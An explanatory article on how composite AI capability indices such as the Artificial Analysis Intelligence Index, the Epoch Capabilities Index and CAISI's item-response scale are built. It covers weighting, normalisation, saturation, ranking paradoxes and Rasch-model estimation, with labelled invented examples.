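# Composite capability indices and item response models for comparing AI developers

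## Why many benchmarks are combined into one number

A composite capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model does across many tests. Companies, researchers and governments use these indices to compare developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and to estimate how far one is ahead of another. The models are mostly large language models, which take in text and often images and produce text, code or commands.

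An index is built from benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school maths word problems, and a model's score is the share of problems it gets right. Most benchmark scores are percentages like this, though 0% and 100% are not always the real limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and that errors in a benchmark can keep the best models below 100%.

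The score also depends on how the tester ran the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used a prompt from Z.ai when it tested that company's model GLM-5.2 on mathematics benchmarks. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

### Saturation

A benchmark's tasks stay the same while models improve, and once the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them. This is called saturation, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that it tends to set in within one to three years. Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 benchmarks, lists near-human performance and a fixed ceiling among the possible definitions. It defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark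 can no longer reliably tell the top models apart, which is the sense that matters for comparing developers.

In a little over three years, the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a hard American high-school mathematics contest, went from nearly impossible for AI models to too easy to rank the best ones. In Epoch AI's data, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 scores 92% on GSM8K but only 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 91% on the OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. By May 2026, CAISI (2026) was reporting a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CAISI's own benchmark of OTIS problems.

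A saturated benchmark can also mislead by hiding a gap between models. In July 2026, CAISI published scores for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 41.7% and Mythos Preview got 80.1%. On 58 problems based on the Stanford Math Tournament, they got 97.8% and 95.0%, with a standard error of 3.5 points on Mythos Preview's score. Someone who saw only the math scores might conclude that Z.ai had caught up with Anthropic.

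Scores near the bottom of the scale have much the same problem. GPT-4 scored 1% on the contest problems, below the 3% scored by Meta's small Llama 3.1-8B, yet it led on GSM8K by 92% to 82%. When nearly every answer is wrong, one or two lucky answers can decide the order. So each benchmark is informative only for models within a certain range of ability, and frontier models eventually move beyond that range. Neither GSM8K nor FrontierMath alone can be used to follow progress from GPT-4 to the models of 2026.

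Developers are also hard to compare at a single moment, because their models have often not been run on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues assembled a table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but had scores for only 1,324 of its 6,802 cells, about one in five. Scores are missing because old models drop out of use before new benchmarks appear, developers choose which results to publish, and outside testers may have limited access. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it has a wider margin of error than the other estimates.

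Even when two models have scores on the same tests, how they compare depends heavily on which test is used. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored two points higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a set of expert-level science problems (74% to 72%) but 16 points lower on PortBench (44% to 60%).

### An invented score table

A made-up example has all of these problems. Three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have four models between them. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, and a dash means that nobody ran the test.

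| Model | School maths | Science questions | Coding | Research maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 96 | 61 | — | 0 |
| Alder 2 | 98 | 80 | 58 | 2 |
| Birch | 97 | 70 | 64 | — |
| Cedar | 99 | — | 61 | 3 |

School maths is saturated, and on research maths nearly every attempt fails. Who leads, and by how much?

One reader averages whatever scores each model has, which puts Birch first with 77.0 and Alder 2 second with 59.5. Birch leads by 17.5 points because it has no score near zero pulling its average down. It never took the research maths test, as the dash in its row shows.

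A more careful reader compares two models at a time, using only the tests that both took. Alder 2 beats Birch, 78.7 to 77.0, and Birch beats Cedar, 80.5 to 80.0, but Cedar beats Alder 2, 54.3 to 52.7. These results form a circle, so there is no leader. Using only tests that all four models took doesn't help, because the only such test is school maths, where Cedar's one-point lead means almost nothing.

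Both readers chose reasonable methods. The first used all the data and the second compared like with like, but they disagree about both the winner and the margin.

### Two ways to build the number

One remedy is to decide in advance which tests count and how much each counts, run every model on all of them, and take the weighted average. This fills the empty cells, but somebody still has to choose the weights. On the two informative tests that Alder 2 and Birch share, science and coding, Alder 2 wins 69 to 67 with equal weights. If coding counts double, because coding is what customers pay for, Birch wins 66.0 to 65.3. The right weighting depends on what the index is for, so further testing can't settle it. The tests also have to change as they saturate. The news report *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes one such overhaul, in which harder business tests replaced saturated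 knowledge tests. After a change like that, scores from the old and new versions are no longer directly comparable.

The alternative is to leave the empty cells empty and fit a scale to the other scores. This method assumes that every model has a capability and every test a difficulty, measured on the same scale, and that a model's expected score on a test depends on how far its capability is above or below the test's difficulty. If the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. A computer then looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores in the table. In the invented table, research maths would get a high difficulty because models that score 98 or 99 on school maths score 2 or 3 on it. The missing score would not directly help or hurt Birch, and two models with no test in common could still be compared through other models and tests that connect them.

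Combining benchmarks this way assumes that one number per model is enough. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, say that this isn't true and that they assumed it for simplicity. In the invented table, Alder 2 is above Birch, Birch is above Cedar, and Cedar is above Alder 2. One number per model can't reproduce that circle, so the fit has to put the three in some order and treat whatever disagrees as noise.

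The statistics behind fitted scales are called item response theory, where an "item" is an exam question. They come from educational testing, where the aim, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, was to compare students who had sat different exams. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) traces the history from the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in 1960, and argues that AI benchmarks are tests in the same sense as exams. However, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI data usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the data the standard tools were built for, and that the models' abilities may cluster.

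### Three indices

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes the best-known weighted-average index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, which the company runs itself. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that the index may not suit every use, but that it is more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric. People who follow new releases quote it as a quick verdict. For example, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) used it in August 2026 to show that a fairly small model in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had matched one of OpenAI's.

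Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale fitted to average scores on whole benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the scale, paid for the research paper behind the index, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper, but the index belongs to Epoch AI. Anthropic has its own version for internal use. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, that version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

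CAISI's scale is also fitted, but it uses results from single tasks instead of benchmark averages. CAISI uses the scale mainly to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones, and it used the same approach with UK AISI in the Kimi K3 assessment. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited that assessment in a letter to the US Commerce Department that August.

### Models, developers, ranks and leads

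All three indices score models, while headlines tend to be about developers. A developer can have several scores. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which have ECI scores of about 161, 159 and 156 in Epoch AI's table. A single model can also have several results, since many models can do more or less reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on the OTIS contest problems in one configuration and 78% in another that allowed it to reason at length. Comparisons usually use the best model from each developer or country and leave out unreleased ones.

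A lead is the gap between the best models of two developers or countries, and it can vary widely for the same rank. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI ranked first on the ECI, 3.1 points ahead of the next developer's best model, xAI's Grok 4. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic ranked first by only 0.8 points over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, so this lead is about three weeks of progress. It is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The 90% interval is 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the true order could easily be reversed.

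Intervals like these mostly reflect uncertainty within one index. They don't account for differences between indices, which can rank the same models in opposite orders. In the scores that Willison quoted in August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna on the Artificial Analysis index, with both models at their maximum reasoning setting. On the ECI, Luna was about four points ahead.

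The choice of tests can change the size of a gap just as much. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On the suite that CAISI had fixed before seeing the results, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The ECI also puts the two models close together, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150, which is some reason to think that the longer lag wasn't peculiar to CAISI's tests. Still, the same model trailed by two months on one set of tests and eight on the other, so part of a measured lead may come from the index rather than the models.

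## Weighted averages: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

A weighted-average index is simple enough that anyone with the component scores can trace each point of a lead back to a particular test. The publisher expresses every score as a number from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights w₁ to wₙ sum to 1 and a model's scores are s₁ to sₙ, then

index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

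The lead of model A over model B is the difference between two such sums. With a and b for the two models' scores, it comes to

lead = 100 × [w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)]

One model's lead over another is a weighted average of the gaps between their scores on the individual tests, so it lies between the smallest gap and the largest. If model A beats model B on every test, A leads under any weights, and the weights affect only the size of the lead. If each model wins some of the tests, the weights can also determine which one leads.

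### What version 5.0.1 contains

Artificial Analysis has used version 5.0.1 of its index since November 2026. This version has nine tests in four categories, and each category gets 25% of the weight. Most of the tests are agentic, meaning the model works through many steps with tools such as a command line.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
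| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce memos, spreadsheets and other files for 91 tasks in simulated business projects | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out 657 office workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer 100 questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to real open-source projects | 15% | Yes |
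| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do 66 technical jobs on a command line | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Do 70 research jobs on a command line | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | Partly |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 hard academic questions | 10% | No |

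*AI Model Evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' catalogue of its tests, tags four of the index's nine tests as private datasets, and those four carry half of the weight. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 in September, it also counted CritPt, whose solutions are secret, and put the private share at 40%, double the earlier figure. Counted that way, the share is now 60%. The private tests are meant to make the index harder for developers to game, but they also prevent outsiders from inspecting much of what they are relying on, beyond the samples that the company has released for some tests.

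Each test's weight is divided among its tasks, so a task in one test can count for much more than a task in another. One CritPt physics problem is worth 0.25 index points, as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions at 0.01 points each. A model that reliably solves four more CritPt problems gains one point, which was the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55) when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1 of the index in June.

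A test's scoring rule can also widen or narrow the gap between two models before the index applies its weights. GDP.pdf credits a model for a task only if its answer meets every criterion, and tasks have about 13 criteria each. If one model meets each criterion 90% of the time and another 95%, and failures are independent, they would pass all 13 on about 25% and 51% of attempts. This turns a 5-point gap into a 26-point gap, worth 1.3 index points instead of 0.25. Real failures probably cluster on the hard tasks, so the effect is likely to be smaller, but the gap would still widen.

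### Making unlike scores addable

Eight of the nine tests yield percentages, which the company can add directly. The ninth, AA-Briefcase, yields an Elo rating, a type of rating from chess. Judges compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one. A statistical fit then gives each model a rating, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the conventional Elo scale, a model 200 points ahead wins about 76% of the time.

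The judges here are language models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the developers that the index compares. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three to reduce any bias toward models from a judge's own family. It also converts pass-or-fail checks into artificial head-to-head matches, which count toward the rating.

Only differences between Elo ratings carry meaning, and the scale has no natural top or bottom. The company therefore has to fix both. It sets GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, to 1000, and converts every rating with the formula

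normalised score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. GPT-5.5 gets 0.25, which contributes 3.75 index points at a weight of 15%. A model rated 200 points higher gets 0.35, or 5.25 index points, so a 200-point Elo lead adds 1.5 index points.

The judges' verdicts don't determine the divisor of 2000. Had the company divided by 1000, the same 200 Elo points would add 3 index points, as if AA-Briefcase had twice its weight, and every rating above 1500 would hit the ceiling. The divisor therefore acts as a second weight, though it doesn't appear in the list of weights. With a divisor of 2000, a 200-point Elo lead on AA-Briefcase counts as much as a 10-percentage-point lead on FrontierCode, and no fact about the models makes this equivalence right or wrong.

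This step is called normalisation, and builders of other indices have faced it for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, sets out the options. One is to set the worst performer to 0 and the best to 1. Another is to divide everyone's score by the leader's. Both make each score depend on who else is in the table, so one exceptional newcomer can lower everyone else's score. Fixed limits such as 500 and 2500 avoid this.

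The index still depends partly on which models are compared, because an Elo rating is relative to the pool of opponents. To limit this, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating on the day the model joins the index. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model architectures with their index scores, found that a total recomputed from current scores may differ from the official one, because the published Elo can change later while the official total keeps the frozen rating. Mistral Large 4's scores in the four categories, 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, average to its official 26.0, allowing for rounding. Freezing keeps old scores stable, but two models on the leaderboard may have ratings from different months and different sets of opponents.

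### Effective weight

The weights that a publisher prints are nominal weights. How much a test really contributes to a lead depends on the weight and on how far apart the models are. Here are two invented models, Dogwood and Elm, on an index with three tests:

| Test | Nominal weight | Dogwood | Elm | Contribution to the lead | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 50% | 98 | 97 | 0.5 | 6% |
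| Coding | 30% | 60 | 50 | 3.0 | 35% |
| Research problems | 20% | 40 | 15 | 5.0 | 59% |
| Index | 100% | 75.0 | 66.5 | 8.5 | 100% |

The last column gives each test's effective weight in this comparison, which is its nominal weight times the gap in scores on that test, divided by the total lead. General knowledge has half of the nominal weight but almost no effective weight, because it is saturated. It mostly raises both scores and shrinks the lead. If the publisher dropped it and split its weight between the other two tests in the same 3:2 proportion, Dogwood's lead would rise from 8.5 points to 16.

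Effective weights can be negative. When version 4.2 launched, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on the index but trailed it on GDP.pdf, 26.2% to 33.2%. GDP.pdf had a weight of 10% at the time, so it reduced Anthropic's lead by 0.7 points.

OpenAI's newer model, Astra, beat its GPT-5.6 Sol on both of the tests that Artificial Analysis had just added. Astra led by 5 percentage points on GDP.pdf, worth 0.5 index points, and by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, worth about 0.6 under the current conversion. Together, the two tests supplied a little over a quarter of Astra's 4-point gain, close to their combined nominal weight of 25%. Nominal and effective weight can therefore agree when no test is saturated and the gaps are similar in size.

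*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces the idea of effective weight to the psychometricians Stanley and Wang. In 1968 they defined a component's effective weight as the covariance between the weighted component and the index, divided by the variance of the index. This equals the average of the pairwise shares in the table above over all pairs of models, with more weight on pairs whose index scores are further apart. A test that separates old models from new ones can therefore have a large effective weight across a whole leaderboard but account for little of the gap between the two leaders.

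Paruolo and colleagues use the example of a dean rating professors to show how far stated weights can mislead. The dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, publications explain 78% of the variation in the final rating and each of the others less than 2%. The dean then rescales the three scores to have equal variance. But if good teachers tend to be good administrators, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two scores, each of those scores explains about three times as much of the variation in the final rating as publications do.

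They found the same thing in published rankings. The 2008 Times Higher Education ranking of universities gave the ratio of teachers to students a weight of 20%, but its influence was only about 9% of the total. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and income 33%, yet the two were about equally influential. The index's components were all strongly correlated, so they ranked countries in much the same way, and the weights were "little more than cosmetic". The weights probably also matter little on a long AI leaderboard that runs from small old models to frontier ones, since better models tend to be better at most things. They matter more near the top, where people look for leads, because the models there are close together and each does better on some tests.

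Correlation also raises the problem of double counting. If two tests measure the same thing, that thing gets the weight of both. The two tests in the coding category make up 25% of the Artificial Analysis index, but the company's catalogue also tags Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt as "coding", which brings the total to 50%. A developer whose models are unusually good at writing and running code may therefore gain from half of the index. Whether this is a flaw is a matter of judgement, since much scientific work involves programming and a science test that avoided it would be less realistic. The OECD handbook discusses a similar case, in which two measures of how far firms had moved online, the share using the internet and the share with a website, had a correlation of 0.88. It leaves open whether they deserved less weight as near-duplicates or full weight as different aspects of the subject.

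### How to choose the weights

Equal weights are the most common choice. They are easy to explain and leave a publisher little room to favour anyone. However, the OECD points out that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that it can hide the lack of any basis for choosing. The publisher also has to decide what to weight equally. Artificial Analysis weights its categories equally. If it weighted the nine tests equally instead, knowledge work would rise to 33%, because it contains three tests, and the other categories would fall to 22% each.

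Another approach is to weight the tests by their value. In what the OECD calls budget allocation, experts divide 100 points among the components. This works for up to about 10 or 12 components, but becomes too confusing with more. For an AI index, the natural standard is economic value, so skills that people pay for should count for more. This gives the index a clear meaning, at least if readers share the experts' view of what matters. But different experts, or the same experts a few months later, may choose different weights.

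The weights in the Artificial Analysis index are judgements, and they can change quickly. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis moved weight toward agentic work and gave its largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. It cut that weight to 10% in September and removed the test from the index in October. The company has given sensible reasons for its changes, chiefly that the index should resemble real use, separate the best models and resist gaming. These reasons can justify raising or lowering a weight, but not choosing 15% over 12%. They also mix two purposes, since a test can get a high weight either because the skill it measures is valuable or because its scores are trustworthy.

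The weights can also come from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. Nobody has to decide which skills matter, and the result doesn't reflect anyone's interests. But the method gives most weight to tests whose scores are correlated and little to a test that measures something the others miss, which may be the most informative one. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights are hard to interpret, and that one OECD index of market regulation replaced them with simpler ones. Fitted scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index also use the data to determine how much each test counts.

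Another option, "benefit of the doubt", gives each participant the weights that produce its highest score. Its defenders say that no participant can then complain of unfair weights. In the OECD's example, three countries tie for first place with perfect scores. A developer does something similar, though informally, when it picks the benchmarks for its own launch announcement.

That example is the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents and internet use. The OECD computed it with five weighting methods. Finland came first or tied for first every time. It was strong on nearly every indicator, and weights matter least for such a country. South Korea came fifth with equal weights but second with weights from a survey in which experts compared the indicators in pairs, because those weights were over 20% each for high-tech exports and university enrolment.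 Norway ranged from fifth to sixteenth. The OECD concludes that weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, and that an index can still be useful if its builders are open about how they made it.

### Other ways to combine the scores

In a weighted average, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another at a constant rate. With the current weights, a gain of 1 percentage point on FrontierCode offsets a loss of 3 points on GDP.pdf. This is why the OECD describes weights as trade-offs and not as measures of importance.

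A geometric mean makes such compensation harder. It raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A model with scores of 90 and 10 on two equally weighted tests has an arithmetic mean of 50 and a geometric mean of 30, while a model with 50 and 50 gets 50 either way. The United Nations switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a country could no longer offset poor health as easily with high income.

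For AI models, switching to a geometric mean would also give more influence to the tests with the lowest scores, where a few lucky answers matter most. A geometric mean responds to ratios, so going from 2% to 4% on a test counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. Dogwood's lead over Elm would grow from 8.5 points to about 16, mainly because 40 is much larger than 15 in relative terms. A model with a zero on any test would get zero for the whole index.

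Standardising the scores has the opposite effect. The publisher subtracts the average score on each test and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores are spread, before taking the weighted average. Every test then has the same spread, which solves the dean's first problem but gives saturated tests influence again. Suppose the standard deviations on Dogwood and Elm's three tests are 1, 10 and 12.5 points. Dogwood is then ahead by 1, 1 and 2 standard deviations, and the share of its lead that comes from general knowledge rises from 6% to 42%, even though the one-point difference on that test may be pure noise. Standardised scores also change whenever somebody adds models to the table, because the averages and standard deviations change.

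Another method is to ignore the size of the gaps and use only the order of the models on each test. The benchmark suite HELM uses the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a model wins across all opponents and tests. The Borda count, an old voting rule, averages a model's ranks and produces the same order. Both rules need no normalisation, because a win counts the same whether the test reports Elo points or percentages. But they don't show how large a lead is. If CAISI's saturated mathematics test and PortBench were combined this way, for example, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview would tie, despite Mythos Preview's huge lead on PortBench.

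### When a third model changes the order of two

Rules based on order have another problem, which people who study elections know well. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates. In their example, nine tests rank three models, which can go by P, Q and R here. Then a fourth model, S, joins:

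| Number of tests | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without S, P and Q tie for first with 10 wins each, and R has 7. Adding S gives Q 19 wins, P 16 and R 9. (The paper prints 17 for P, an error that doesn't affect the order.) P, Q and R are still in the same order on every test, but Q now leads overall because it beats S on all of them, while P loses to S on three.

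One could instead compare the models two at a time, with the model that does better on more tests winning each pair. Adding S then can't affect the result between P and Q. But the results here form a circle, as they did with Alder, Birch and Cedar: P beats Q by 6 tests to 3, Q beats R by 7 to 2, and R beats P by 5 to 4.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks. Suppose that an index uses only the order of the models on each test, and has to produce a consistent ranking for any possible combination of orders. Then it can't meet all three of these conditions:

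- no single test always dictates the result;
- a model that wins on every test ranks higher;
- the order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.

The mean win rate fails the last condition, so a developer could change the order at the top of a leaderboard by releasing a weak model.

A weighted average of percentages doesn't have this problem, because each model's score depends only on its own results. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the average uses the size of the gaps between scores. In the Artificial Analysis index, only the Elo component depends on the other models, and freezing the ratings keeps new models from changing scores the company has already published. But a weighted average treats a point on one test as comparable to a point on another. Zhang and Hardt note that a test on which scores vary widely can then almost determine the result.

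They measured how easily the rankings change in both kinds of index. For indices that average scores, they imagined replacing a share of the correct answers in a test with random ones. This shrinks all the gaps between models on that test by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so it is mathematically equivalent to lowering the test's weight. They then searched for the combination of such changes that would alter the overall ranking most. For indices that use win rates, they took the top 20% of models and searched for lower-ranked models whose inclusion would change the order at the top.

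They compared this sensitivity with diversity, the degree to which the tests in an index rank the models differently. More diverse indices were more sensitive. When sensitivity was measured as the share of model pairs that could change places, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 across seven indices that use averages and 0.61 across eleven that use win rates. In SuperGLUE, a set of fairly similar language tests, 12% of pairs could change places, compared with 54% in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense. Even when no test could lose more than half of its weight relative to another, some model on that leaderboard could still move by 45% of the length of the list.

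The result makes sense because weights hardly matter when all tests agree, but then there is little point in having more than one. An index of many different skills includes some on which models differ, so someone has to decide how much each skill counts. The Artificial Analysis index aims for variety, so its close contests are probably sensitive to weights, although Zhang and Hardt didn't test it. Their numbers look worse than everyday experience for two reasons. First, they come from a search for the most damaging changes, which no publisher would make on purpose. Second, they measure changes in rank, not in points. The Open LLM data covered the top 100 of several thousand models, where a fraction of a point may separate neighbours, so many models can change places without any large lead disappearing.

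In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked when these problems do not arise. They used HELM's results on MMLU, a collection of tests in 57 school and university subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as votes on how to rank the models. They did find the familiar problems, and in 44 of the 57 subjects, adding a model could flip the order of two others. In world history, for example, adding the weak model Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5.

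Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings might occur, but real measurements are more regular. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. In one, the models can be arranged in a line, such as from small to large, so that each measure has a peak on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it. When the researchers compared small groups of models by majority, the ranking was consistent in 94% of cases, against 67% for random orders.

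The consistency of majority voting depends on which measures are combined. With three measures of accuracy, the majority ranking was consistent every time, but HELM's accuracy measures differ mostly in how strictly they match the wording of an answer, so their rankings could hardly differ. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the majority ranking was consistent only 81% of the time. This fits Zhang and Hardt's finding that the ranking is less stable when the measures disagree. Like the other rules based on order, majority voting can establish that one developer's model beats another's, but not by how much.

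## Estimating capability from single tasks: the CAISI scale

CAISI builds its scale from results on single tasks, such as one mathematics problem or one bug in a program. The data form a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each task, and most entries record only success or failure. CAISI then uses a formula from item response theory (IRT) to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty.

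### The one-parameter model

If model i has capability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the formula gives the probability that the model solves the task as

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Psychometricians call this the Rasch model, or the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), because each task has only one parameter, its difficulty. An equivalent way to write it is

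ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ − δⱼ

The log-odds of success are capability minus difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

Take two invented models, Fir with a capability of 1 and Hazel with a capability of 0, and give them three tasks:

| Task | Difficulty | Fir's chance | Hazel's chance | Gap | Fir's odds divided by Hazel's |
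|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 88% | 73% | 15 points | 2.7 |
| Medium | 0 | 73% | 50% | 23 points | 2.7 |
| Hard | 2 | 27% | 12% | 15 points | 2.7 |

The gap in percentage points varies from task to task, but the ratio of the odds doesn't, because the difficulty cancels out. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. If it held for AI models, one developer's lead over another would be the same size on any set of tasks, apart from chance. This is a strong assumption because it requires Fir's odds of success to be higher than Hazel's by the same factor on every task, so Hazel couldn't be better than Fir at programming but worse at mathematics.

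*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work for AI agents, reports a 1PL fit to results from eleven models that each attempted 250 tasks four times. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for a top group that includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61% for a middle group, and 42% for a lower group that includes Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3. The gaps between adjacent groups are 16 and 19 percentage points, but they are almost equal in log-odds, at 0.76 and 0.77. The top group's odds of success are 4.6 times the lower group's, and the 1PL formula applies that ratio to every task. The top group should therefore succeed 34% of the time on tasks where the lower group succeeds 10% of the time, and 98% of the time where the lower group succeeds 90% of the time.

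Truong and Koyejo note that AI models often give the same answer every time when testers switch off random variation. For such a model, a 70% chance of solving a task can mean that it solves 70% of the tasks at that level of difficulty.

### Estimating capabilities and difficulties together

Nobody knows the capabilities or the difficulties in advance, so a computer has to find both from the table. In this invented one, 1 means success and 0 means failure:

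| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Larch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Maple | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Models that solved it | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

For any choice of capabilities and difficulties, the formula gives a probability for each of the twelve results. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole table, and the computer looks for the choice that makes it as large as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The search can go like this:

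1. Set every capability and difficulty to 0. All the chances are then 50%, so the expected total is 2 tasks for each model and 1.5 models for each task.
2. Compare these expectations with the table. Juniper solved one task more than expected and Maple one fewer. Tasks A and B had half a success more than expected, and C and D half a success fewer.
3. Move each number by, say, half of its error. Juniper rises to 0.5 and Maple falls to −0.5. The difficulty of A and B falls to −0.25, and that of C and D rises to 0.25.
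4. Work out the expectations again. Juniper's is now 2.48 tasks, still short of 3, so repeat from step 2.

The capabilities settle at 1.29 for Juniper, 0 for Larch and −1.29 for Maple, and the difficulties settle at −0.87 for tasks A and B and 0.87 for C and D. The expected totals now match the actual totals in every row and column. For example, Juniper has a 90% chance of solving each of the two easier tasks and a 60% chance of solving each of the two harder ones, so its expected total is 3.

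Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would fit the table equally well, because only the differences matter. The scale therefore needs a chosen zero point, and *CWE-bench* sets the average capability to zero. Perfect scores cause another problem. If Juniper had also solved task D, a higher capability would always fit its row better, so its estimate would grow without limit. A common remedy is a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing any results about how capabilities and difficulties are spread. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which fits the 1PL model to coding agents, uses such priors. They keep the estimates finite by pulling extreme values toward the middle, which can shrink a lead slightly, especially for models with few results.

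Estimating everything at once, called joint estimation, also introduces a bias, because there are only a few results for each unknown. Suppose two models attempt many tasks, and the better model solves two-thirds of the tasks that only one of them solves. The correct estimate of the gap between them is ln 2, or 0.69, but joint estimation gives twice that, 1.39. The overestimate shrinks quickly as more models attempt each task, and by the usual approximation it is about 3% with the 35 models in CAISI's fits. Truong and Koyejo describe two ways to avoid the bias. Conditional estimation removes the capabilities from the calculation while it finds the difficulties, and marginal estimation treats the capabilities as draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve.

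Assuming that capability follows a bell curve is reasonable for thousands of schoolchildren, but less so for a few dozen AI models from a handful of companies. Jiang and colleagues tested four estimation tools on simulated data modelled on six language-model benchmarks, across 18,000 combinations of conditions. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster tools could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or their capabilities didn't follow a bell curve. CAISI hasn't said which estimation method it uses.

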